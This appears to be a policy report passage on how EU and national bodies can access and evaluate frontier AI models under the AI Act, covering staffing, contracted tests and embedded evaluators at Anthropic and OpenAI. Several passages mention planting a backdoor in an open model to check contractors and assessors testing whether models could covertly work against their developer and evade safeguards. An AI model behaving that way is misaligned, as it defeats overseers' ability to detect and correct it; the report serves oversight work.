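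Countries have also chosen very different kinds of authority. A complainant using the Commission's list would first take a complaint about the recruitment tool to a consumer-protection agency in Latvia, a cybersecurity agency in Italy and a government minister in Ireland. Most of the countries that Cullen International surveyed planned to divide the work among several authorities. Poland chose to create a single new one, which sets it apart from almost every other member state, according to Króliński's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. A new authority can hire for the job from the start, while an existing regulator already has inspectors, lawyers and experience of dealing with companies.

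### National technical bodies

The national bodies best able to test a frontier model are often not the ones that enforce the AI Act. Germany gave its telecoms regulator the power to enforce the Act, but the country's main technical expertise on hacking is at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), its cybersecurity agency.

The BSI was in contact with Anthropic within days of the Mythos announcement in April. ZDFheute's *Claude Mythos von Anthropic* reports that the agency could not test the model, but its staff learned something about how it worked by talking to the developers. Even this limited contact was unusual. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic.

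Talks did not quickly lead to access. In May, the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, told German lawmakers that neither EU nor national authorities had tested Mythos and that her agency had to rely on its British and American counterparts, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*. She also warned that Chinese companies seemed close to building similar models and might not offer them even to selected partners. In that case, a European agency could neither test the models itself nor rely on an ally's results.

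In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, a spokesman for Germany's digital ministry said that European companies and security authorities must have access to such models (Rinke (2026), in *Bundesregierung*). The government's National Security Council had by then decided to found an AI security institute, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Hackerangriff von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). Plattner went further in October, calling for regulation beyond voluntary commitments and a body to check that companies comply (quoted in dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*). The AI Act already provides much of this for GPAI models, but through the AI Office rather than the BSI.

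France created a specialised body earlier, launching the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in 2025 as a partnership of existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* describes INESIA's scope as much narrower than UK AISI's. No public account mentions INESIA receiving a closed frontier model before release.

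The French cybersecurity organisation Campus Cyber (2026) relied on UK AISI's results when it assessed Mythos in May. It judged the model's improvement probably real, subject to an independent European check. In *AI and Cybersecurity*, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology (CIANum) says it wants INESIA to become the centre of a European evaluation network that includes leading AI laboratories.

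France was ahead in creating an institute and Germany in talking to Anthropic about Mythos, but neither is publicly known to have tested the model. UK AISI also lacks legal powers, and its record of testing such models may have mattered more in securing access. A German institute would probably do more to secure access by publishing good evaluations of open-weight models than by waiting for a stronger legal mandate. It could start those evaluations without anyone's permission.

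### Access under other laws

Four other EU laws can give regulators access to parts of a company's technology, but none gives a national authority a general right to evaluate a frontier model.

| Law | Who can use it | What it can open | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data-protection authorities | Personal data, related information, premises and computer equipment | Only questions about personal data |
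| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Mainly the Commission, for the largest services | Databases and algorithms of very large platforms and search engines | Does not cover a model that a company merely sells to other businesses |
| Cyber Resilience Act | National market surveillance authorities | Records of how a company designs software and devices and repairs their flaws | Main duties begin in December 2027 |
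| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | National and EU financial supervisors | Records, premises and systems of technology suppliers | Only suppliers that financial companies use |

Data protection law is the most promising route for the recruitment case because authorities can use it now. CVs are personal data, and the American developer that receives them from the tool normally processes them on someone else's behalf. The GDPR lets authorities question such processors directly. An authority could ask which version of the model scored a particular applicant and whether the developer kept the records. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent for refusing the Commission access to a model under the AI Act.

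Data-protection authorities may also have reason to test a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because people may be able to extract the data from it. An authority could therefore check whether a model reveals someone's address or medical history when prompted, but it could not use the same power to test whether the model can attack a power station.

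These authorities can act fast. In January 2025, Italy's authority sent questions to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and, two days later, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the answers wholly inadequate. The authority did not get access to the model. If a company has a European headquarters, the authority in that country, often Ireland, usually handles cases against it, and other authorities can step in only under special procedures. When the Irish authority took the social network X to court in August 2024, X agreed within days to suspend its use of certain European posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and the authority did not have to test the model.

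**Platform law.** On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X's use of Grok, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it. The main question was whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to its platform in the EU. Earlier that month, the Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

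The DSA lets the Commission inspect a very large platform's premises and order access to, and explanations of, its databases and algorithms. The word "algorithms" could include a language model that runs inside the platform if read broadly, but a company might argue that it covers only the systems that select and display content. In either case the investigation concerns the platform's risks, so these powers would suit an inquiry into how Grok responds to requests for sexualised images much better than one into whether the same model could help to make a biological weapon.

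National authorities have a smaller role under the Digital Services Act (DSA), because the Commission leads on the systemic risks of the largest platforms. The DSA would cover the recruitment tool only if it were part of one of those platforms. LinkedIn is one, so if LinkedIn built the tool into its site, the AI Office would also supervise the tool under the AI Act.

**Product security.** The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, including remote services that a product cannot work without and that its manufacturer is responsible for. It could cover the servers behind a developer's own chatbot app. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give national cybersecurity teams and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Authorities will later be able to demand internal records to check that a product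 is secure.

The powers under the Cyber Resilience Act concern how easily someone can break into a product. A model that is excellent at breaking into other people's computers can still run in a well-protected app, so regulators would learn almost nothing from full compliance about the dangerous hacking ability that made Mythos famous.

**Financial supervision.** DORA comes closer to giving national supervisors a right of inspection. When a bank uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function, its contract must let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. If a German bank relied on an American model to detect fraud, its supervisor could use that right to examine how the developer ran the service and protected the data. The right probably would not extend to testing the model's dangerous abilities, because DORA is about keeping financial services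 running.

The EU's three financial authorities also directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Supervisors may therefore find it easier to inspect the cloud company that hosts a model than the company that trained it.

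DORA was of little help with Mythos because supervisors can't audit a service their banks don't have. ActuIA reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England received a briefing on the model but the EU did not. The head of Germany's central bank appealed for wider access, but there is no public report of a European financial supervisor formally demanding access to the model.

The French company Mistral is developing an alternative for banks that lack access to Mythos, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers that letting Mythos scan the military's source code would create an irreparable dependency. Mensch had a competing product to sell, but his concern also applies to supervisors. An authority that uses a foreign company's model to search a national payment system for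 flaws may have to show that company the system's code.

### Central supervision and national knowledge

Central supervision has clear advantages for access to the models themselves. A developer can build one secure testing environment for the AI Office more easily than 27 for national authorities. Dividing Europe's few skilled evaluators among those authorities would leave most of them with too few. A small country would also find it harder than the Commission to convince a large American company that refusing access would be expensive.

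The argument is much weaker for products. A recruitment tool that works fairly in English may mark down Hungarian surnames in Slovakia, and an official in Brussels is less likely to think of testing for this. National authorities also hear complaints first and can act quickly. They can give the maker of a faulty tool at most 15 working days to fix it, while the AI Office may take four months to tell a national authority whether it will pursue a case.

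But speed and local knowledge depend on a competent authority. *AI-Act-Enforcement*, a German magazine article from June 2026, calls this the weakest part of the system. It predicts fairly uniform enforcement for GPAI models but up to 27 different approaches to the products built on them, so the consequences of a breach would depend on which country's authority is responsible and how well it is staffed. The Act's rules on joint investigations could help when a high-risk tool causes serious problems in several countries, because a country with experienced testers could share the work with a country that has none.

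The AI Act gives national authorities too little opportunity to contribute their knowledge to tests of the models. Article 75 lets them receive information from the AI Office, but the AI Office may also need their evidence. In the recruitment case, the authority has 1,000 realistic CVs in the local language and good evidence that scores differ with the applicant's name. If the AI Office already had access to the model to evaluate threats to fundamental rights, it could run those CVs on the version in question and send the authority the scores, without the developer having to give anyone else access.

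## Whether European bodies can evaluate models themselves

To find out whether a new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Office would need more than access to it. Biologists would have to work out which steps are hard for an amateur, and engineers would have to turn those steps into tests that the developer had never seen. The office would need a secure place to run the tests, enough computing power to repeat them many times, and money to pay for it all. It would also have to finish before the developer replaced the model. The EU has some of everything it needs, but its shortage of specialists is the most serious because without them the office can't judge whether the tests it buys are any good.

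### The people at the AI Office

Only a fraction of the AI Office supervises frontier models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which mainly promote research, innovation or the use of AI. The AI Safety unit, known inside the Commission as A3, oversees the most capable models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had 36 staff on 28 July 2026. A few days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gave the number as 37.

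Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that Virkkunen had given the European Parliament a higher figure in June, with over 40 people in the unit and more than 140 in the whole office. Departures or a different way of counting temporary staff could explain the difference. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but even the lowest figure overstates the number of full-time evaluators because the same people prepared the Code of Practice and hold the talks with companies.

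The office is growing. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that another 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. Forkast described what may be the same expansion as 40 contract posts, bringing the total to about 165. That looks too low, because Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* had already counted about 145 staff. Forkast probably added the new posts to an older figure of 125. Some of the new posts are for legal officers, paralegals and operations specialists, so the number of people who can test a model will grow by fewer than 40.

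Estimates of the staff required are much higher. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030, and Dagens PS put the likely need at over 150. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units combined. Supporters of strong enforcement have an interest in high numbers, and the three figures cover slightly different jobs. Even so, the lowest is about four times the present staff of the safety unit.

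The office also lacked key leaders in its early period. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Sioli ran it alongside the rest of the office. Matthieu Delescluse was then appointed to the post (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety.

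The Lead Scientific Adviser's post stayed empty even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, but according to The Brussels Times, the Commission announced only in July 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. By then the office had chosen outside contractors to build its tests.

The scientific panel had held its first meeting by the same date. Its 60 members can criticise a test design, point out a danger nobody is testing for, or tell the office that a result is implausible. But a member with a university job may not be free for a month of full-time testing at short notice. The panel is therefore better suited to reviewing evaluations than carrying them out.

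### Pay, contracts and nationality

AI Office vacancies in 2025 offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so this is a good income compared with most professions. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more to candidates it badly wants.

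The office's technology specialists also lack the job security that usually compensates for lower public-sector pay. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains that their contracts come up for renewal every year and cannot last more than six years in total. If all 36 members of the safety unit had such contracts, the unit would lose an average of six people a year even if everyone stayed the full six years. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds in 2024. Those who started soon afterwards will reach the limit around 2030, by which time Pour Demain wants the supervisory staff to have grown to 160.

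Staff must also be EU citizens, so a Brazilian researcher who has lived in Paris for ten years could not join the safety unit without becoming a citizen of an EU country. According to Transformer, an informal wish to balance the 27 nationalities narrows the choice further, and recruitment takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

The unit has hired some strong candidates despite these obstacles. Its early recruits included researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Keeping such people may be harder, since at least two members of the AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025.

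Money would solve only part of the staffing problem. The Commission could fund more posts next year, but offering permanent contracts and higher pay bands for a few technical jobs would require it to treat AI specialists differently from its other staff. Farrell, who works on AI policy at Pour Demain, recommends that the Commission look for administrative solutions like those the British government found.

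### Buying tests from outside

The office has tried to make up for its small staff by hiring contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the office's main tender at €9,080,000. The European Commission's tender notice divides the work into six lots, five for particular risks and one for testing software.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors that have announced their part |
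|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Offensive hacking | None found by early December |
| 3 | Loss of control | None found by early December |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
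| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | None found by early December |

For each risk, the contractors hold workshops with the office to agree on how harm could occur and what level of ability would be alarming. They then write new tests, adapt public ones, and produce a standard procedure for reporting results. The office can also order harder work, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

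FAR.AI announced three years of work on the first lot, including assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Technopolis Group's work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Neither announcement gives a date by which the office will have a complete set of tests.

The new tests will be private to the Commission, which is a real advantage over published ones. Suppose a model can solve half the questions in a public test but has also memorised the answers to a fifth of them from its training data. Its expected score is:

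0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

An evaluator would therefore overestimate the model's ability by ten percentage points. The error can be more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because a company can make its model look safer than it is by training it to refuse the exact questions in a public test. Private tests avoid both problems as long as the company can't log the questions.

The budget is modest, at about €1.5 million per lot if spread evenly, or €500,000 a year. A year's funding for one risk would pay for roughly one or two of the cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Contractors should be able to use the same test on many models, which lowers the cost per model, but an uplift study with hundreds of participants could use up a large part of that funding.

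### Computers, secure rooms and time

An evaluator that uses a closed model through an API relies on the developer's computers, but it needs its own to run an open-weight model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for the conversation being processed. A European institution can afford that, though running thousands of long test attempts at a reasonable speed takes considerably more chips.

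Most of the facilities under construction are for cybersecurity. ENISA and the JRC are building a platform that will let organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health try AI tools on mock networks. These networks would not help the AI Office study manipulation or biological weapons. The European Commission also plans a call for a wider EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. This capacity will cover cybersecurity and support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessment of models. The Commission has not said whether either project could hold the weights of a closed model.

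Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its supervisory resources on hacking and loss of control. The tender covers a broader set of risks, but hacking has its own lot and is also getting a platform and a new evaluation capacity.

Even a well-funded test can arrive too late. On METR's trend, the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year contract. The trend may not last, but if contractors deliver a fixed set of tests in 2027, some will probably already be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. The tender partly allows for this by requiring regular briefings on new models and methods. The office should also expect to replace tests throughout the contracts and to reserve some of the money for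 dangers nobody has identified yet.

### What Europe learns from Chinese open-weight models

European bodies can practise evaluating models with published weights without anybody's consent. In October 2026, the JRC and ENISA confirmed that they were testing Chinese ones, according to *EU’s cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The JRC is comparing them with leading American and European systems. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for licences or special access. ENISA's director, Lepassaar, said his agency was testing "a couple" of them.

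Neither body has named the Chinese models, described its tests in detail or published findings. The JRC's comparison covers the models' capabilities, shortcomings and risks. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that also relayed Politico's report, added that the centre was considering scientific uses for them. A Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus. The work is therefore evidence that the JRC can run these models, but not yet that it can assess their most dangerous abilities.

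Such tests matter partly because Chinese developers publish so few of their own. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31. Nine of those 31 had results available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a European company choosing a Chinese model will often have no safety results from its developer. A published comparison by the JRC would therefore be valuable even if fairly basic.

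The AI Office could also use open-weight models to check its contractors. It could train a backdoor into one and ask a contractor to assess the model without disclosing the backdoor. If the contractor reported nothing unusual, the office would learn that the contractor's methods can miss such a backdoor. The office would not need any company's permission, but it would need staff who could prepare the model and judge the contractor's report.

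Evaluating open models is not a substitute for evaluating closed ones, however. If an open Chinese model fails to break into a simulated network, evaluators still can't reliably infer whether Mythos 5 would succeed. Many of a closed model's safeguards, such as its filters, also run on the company's servers, so evaluators can't study them by downloading another developer's model. A bad result is also easier to act on when the model is closed, because the company can add a safeguard, whereas it can't recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied.

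ENISA works with both open and closed models. Stanciuc reported that by October the agency had access to advanced models from Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. It can therefore run the same exercise on open and closed models and measure how much they differ in hacking ability.

### The British and American institutes

The British government has built what the EU lacks, though without a law behind it.

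| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145 in July 2026, including 36 or 37 in the AI Safety unit | About 250 in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff |
| Funding, as compared in 2025 | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Tests of closed frontier models | None published | Several published, including tests of Mythos Preview |
| Legal power | Can order access | None |

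Neither sum is an annual budget for testing, and the AI Office has many other tasks. Even so, UK AISI had more than twice as many technical staff in 2025 as the AI Office's safety unit had total staff in 2026.

The institute had hiring advantages from the beginning. In less than three months, it hired people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Farrell explains that the government could offer technical experts double the normal civil-service salary because it counted their pay as research and development, which falls under its capital budget. It also approved whole classes of posts at once, so managers didn't need separate approval for each. The institute accepts people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

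In April, the institute published its tests of Mythos within six days of the model's announcement. Ministers could use this work almost immediately, and two days later the government sent business leaders an open letter about the danger and how to respond.

UK AISI had no way to compel Anthropic to provide Mythos 5.1 when the company refused, whereas the AI Office could at least threaten a fine.

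The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, far less than the British institute received. It too was set up to test companies' models by agreement, with no power to compel them. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. The JRC has yet to publish results of this kind. CAISI also buys expertise. SecureBio (2026), a member of the AI Office's consortium on biological risks, says it had already won a CAISI contract for similar evaluations.

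The AI Office does some testing alongside such institutes. The European Commission says it took part in an international exercise on AI agents, which followed earlier rounds in San Francisco and Paris. The participants were as interested in the methods as in the scores, because small changes in a test's design can significantly alter the result. Joint exercises give a small team experience that would take years to gain alone, but they don't produce findings about a particular company's model that the office could rely on in a legal dispute.

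### Who the evaluators depend on

There are so few qualified evaluators that some of the AI Office's staff have previously worked for the industry. Möller came from Google, and Wout Schellaert, who joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left, had evaluated safety for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023. People with this background know how companies test models and where a report is likely to lack detail. The risk of a conflict of interest is greater when staff expect to return to the industry, and more of them will expect to if their contracts must end after six years.

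Contractors with clients in the industry pose a more serious problem. A firm that earned 40 percent of its income from a developer and also wrote private tests for the AI Office would have a reason to avoid tests on which that developer's model would do badly. Its employees may also bring knowledge of the questions to their work for the developer. The rules on experts' independence apply to people whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model, so they may not cover a firm that only writes the tests. The office could set stricter terms in the contract, such as separate teams for the two clients and disclosure of all income from AI companies.

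Contractors may have policy commitments as well as financial ones. SaferAI belongs to the biological-risk consortium and was also among the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. A company facing a bad result might argue that one of the evaluators had already wanted a crackdown. The office would be in a stronger position if its own staff had repeated the decisive part of the test, even though campaigning for enforcement doesn't make a measurement wrong.

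Government evaluators can also become less independent of one another when they share contractors. UK AISI paid SaferAI about £64,000 to review its risk assessment methods, under a contract recorded on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. SecureBio works for both the American side and the European regulator's side. Shared contractors spread good methods quickly, but if SecureBio overlooked the same step in two sets of tests, American and European officials could both conclude that a model was safe and wrongly treat each other's results as confirmation.

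Relying on companies' own tests is a different kind of dependence, and Martino Lena warns that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces. According to Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game*, a JRC report found that many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, cover narrow tasks, are closed to outside inspection and can be manipulated to produce a good score. The office can still rerun a company's test to check the result, but it needs tests from elsewhere to find out what the company left out.

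The office might also have to pay a company it supervises. At the prices UK AISI reported, 500 long attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks would cost about $500,000. That is a large sum for the AI Office but a trivial one for a frontier developer, so the payment would give the company little influence. The terms of the account matter more, because free credits would save the office money but could let the company decide how many attempts the office gets. An access decision that specifies the amount of testing avoids this, whoever pays for the computing.

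Evaluators often use another AI model to mark answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. If that model comes from the company under test, or from its main competitor, its mistakes may favour one company over the other. Evaluators can guard against this with little effort by having specialists mark a random sample by hand.

### How much expertise the office can buy

A small office may be able to test the most advanced models, despite criticism of its size. In October, Virkkunen said about ten companies had such models. Testing one model from each, with six people spending eight weeks per model, would take 480 person-weeks. That is about 30 percent of the roughly 1,600 working weeks a unit of 36 has in a year. Contractors could do much of the work, and they can pay market salaries and hire people who are not EU citizens.

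Even UK AISI buys evaluations from outside. Contracts Finder (2025), a British procurement site, lists a £2.3 million contract for a fund that paid for such evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. The institute wanted to increase the number of its tests "massively". The AI Office can cite this to show that outsourcing is normal. The European Commission also states in its FAQ that it had set up the necessary structures and competencies before its powers began.

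But UK AISI had a large technical staff to choose and check the evaluations it bought, and a contractor's results can be hard to interpret correctly. Suppose a contractor runs an uplift study on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Twenty amateurs use only a search engine, and four succeed. Another 20 also use the model, and eight succeed. The contractor reports that it found no statistically significant uplift.

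The statement is accurate, but the success rate doubled from 20 to 40 percent. With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The model might make no difference, or it might make an amateur several times more likely to succeed. The contractor would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. A good statistician would have rejected the design before the office paid for it, but an office without one might find the report reassuring and stop investigating.

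Technical mistakes can be harder to spot than statistical ones. A contractor may not have given the model a tool that a real criminal would use, and someone who reads only the final report will not notice. The office therefore needs people who have run such tests and can repeat part of the work. A rough minimum would be a team of 15, with two specialists for each of the tender's five risks and five engineers and statisticians to support them.

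A unit of 36 has room for such a team, but only if its managers protect the specialists from other work. If ten companies each update a report on their most capable model every six months, the unit will receive at least 20 long technical documents a year, as well as incident reports and answers to its formal questions. In a crisis like that of July 2026, the specialists who should be testing models would also be the obvious people to read the companies' explanations. The new posts may help more by taking this work off the specialists than by adding more specialists.

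The contracts are also temporary. If only FAR.AI and the other contractors know how the private tests work, the office could have trouble maintaining them after 2028, just as the first of its own specialists approach the end of their six years. The office should insist on getting the code and instructions, and its staff should run every important test at least once while the contractor is still available to answer questions.

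In November 2026, before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their safety and security risks, according to Calea Europeană. They also asked for EU measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for investment in European frontier models. Hungary had proposed a team of independent evaluators whom the authorities would vet in advance. Vetting can take months, so this would help most when a model was causing harm.

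The evaluation capacity that the Commission expects in 2027 could meet part of the Finnish and Estonian request, though the Commission has so far promised only that it will cover cybersecurity. If it were set up inside the Commission, it would face the same limits on pay, contracts and nationality as the AI Office. An outside centre could avoid those limits, but it would probably hire some of its first experts from the AI Office's own safety unit unless it recruited widely beyond Brussels.

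## Proposals for permanent and earlier access

A larger AI Office would still have to negotiate or order access to each model separately, and it would often get that access after the model had gone on sale. Several proposals would give outsiders earlier or permanent access. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let evaluators work inside their offices. Hungary wants a European team that could stop a dangerous model during development. Governments could also agree on access before a release, or divide the testing among themselves.

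| Proposal | Who tests | When | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Since October 2026 | Close to an employee's | METR's donors | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Pilots of six weeks to four months, where known | Agreed with each assessor | Varies; Transluce takes no fee | Mostly the assessors, subject to redactions | OpenAI |
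| Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team | EU experts | During development and testing | Inside the company | Not reported | Not reported | The team |
| Pre-release agreements | Government institutes | Before release | Set by each agreement | Mainly governments | Set by each agreement | The company |
| Shared testing | Several governments' institutes | Before or after release | Whatever each institute has obtained | Governments | Still under discussion | The company |

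Only Hungary's plan would let the testers stop a release. Under the other plans, the company would decide whether to release a model, subject to the Commission's existing power to restrict it.

### The AI Office's plans for embedded evaluation

On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission defines this as giving qualified outside evaluators "employee-like access to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation" over an extended period. Embedded evaluators can watch a model change during training, read the logs of its internal use, and ask an engineer why nobody acted on a warning, whereas an evaluator who tests a finished model for four weeks sees only one version of it.

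The call gives two examples of the approach: a white paper by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It also refers applicants to principles drawn up by Apollo Research. The AI Evaluator Forum also produced AEF-1, a standard that Christoph describes as setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, depth of access and transparency.

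In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that METR also wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

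The AI Office has left nearly everything open. It asks whether evaluators should stay continuously or visit periodically, whether they should see internal-only models and hear about new training methods in advance, who should settle disputes about scope, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators. The published questions don't cover who should pay or what evaluators should tell the AI Office. The second omission is serious, because if evaluators report only to the company and the public, the regulator could see only a redacted report.

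The workshop will not make rules, but it could affect what companies have to do. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If specialists come to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, such as loss of control, the AI Office could ask a company why it does not use it. The company might answer that the article covers how it tests its models but does not cover whom it admits to its premises.

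### METR at Anthropic

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators, and six METR employees had started work by 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators the confidential material and lets them publish their conclusions.

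The METR team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic makes some exceptions for architecture when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

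Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. If METR found that a new design made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, and Anthropic redacted the details of the design, METR could still publish its conclusion and object to the redaction, but readers could not check the evidence themselves.

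These terms belong to the most generous of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits the working arrangements but is misleading about power, because bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR was chosen by Anthropic and can only publish what it finds.

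### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
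| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Not disclosed | Not disclosed in detail |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a further assessment planned for 2027 | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
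| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Monitor and debug training runs | Not disclosed | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will publish some findings |

This access is considerably more than outsiders had before. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get more than the agreed access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

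An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to publish what it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the tool's logs, before publishing that. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

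Critics focused on the limits of the assessors' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

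The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them in a dispute over how they shared information.

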